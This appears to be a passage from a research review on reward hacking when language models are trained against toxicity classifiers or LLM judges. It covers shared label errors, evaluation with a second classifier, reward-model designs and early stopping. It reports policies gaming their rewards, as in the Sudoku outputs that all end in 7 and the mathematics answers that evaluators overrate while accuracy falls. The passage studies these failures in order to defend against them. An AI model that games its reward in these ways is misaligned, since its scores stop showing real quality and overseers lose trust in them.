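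Reward models that learn from comparisons can differ by an arbitrary constant for each prompt, which must be corrected before they are combined. Eisenstein and colleagues note that models that learn from ratings of single texts, such as toxicity labels, don't need this correction. But many of the available toxicity classifiers derive from Jigsaw's labels, so they may miss the same texts. Suppose three classifiers each miss 5% of abusive texts. If their misses were independent, all three would miss the same text only 0.0125% of the time. If errors in the shared labels caused four of those five percentage points, all three would miss at least 4% of abusive texts.

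Shared errors also weaken the common practice of testing with a second classifier. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with the same base model as the one that had picked the outputs scored those outputs higher than unrelated models did. Their larger evaluation model had the same training data as the smaller ones, so they worried that it might repeat the smaller models' errors and added a language-model judge that had not been trained on those data. For detoxification, a test classifier with different labels and a different base model would be more convincing than another RoBERTa trained on Jigsaw's comments.

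Other proposals change the reward model itself. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews ways of combining reward models that need less computation, such as putting several output layers on one shared network, and notes that more elaborate designs generally slow down scoring. *IR³* (2026) proposes splitting a learned reward into a sound part and a gameable part, then ignoring or penalising the gameable part. To apply this to toxicity, someone would first have to establish that a feature such as the absence of identity words belongs in the gameable part.

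### Stopping early

Early stopping needs no new classifier. Gao and colleagues' curve is flat near its peak, so a developer who misses the best stopping point by a factor of two would lose less than a tenth of the gain. But the classifier's score keeps rising past the peak, so developers can't use it to decide when to stop. Pang and colleagues similarly point out that choosing β requires some other measure of quality. Most projects that report detoxification results could afford to rate a few hundred outputs from each of several checkpoints.

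Stopping training early doesn't help if the gaming starts immediately. In the Sudoku experiment, most outputs ended in 7 soon after training began, and the policy was never worth keeping.

### Language models as judges

A language model can judge relevance and fluency as well as toxicity, which makes it an attractive replacement for a classifier, but the evidence on using one as the reward comes from other tasks. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used language models' evaluations as the reward for training on school mathematics problems. Accuracy improved at first, then declined with longer training while the reward kept rising. Using several evaluators made the reward smoother but did not prevent the decline, so the policy had apparently learned to produce answers that all of them overrated.

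Language models used as judges may also bring back the biases they are meant to remove. In one test, nearly all the models rated speakers of African American English as more toxic. The researchers could see accuracy falling on mathematics problems because the answers were known, but with toxic comments only human readers could reveal the same decline.
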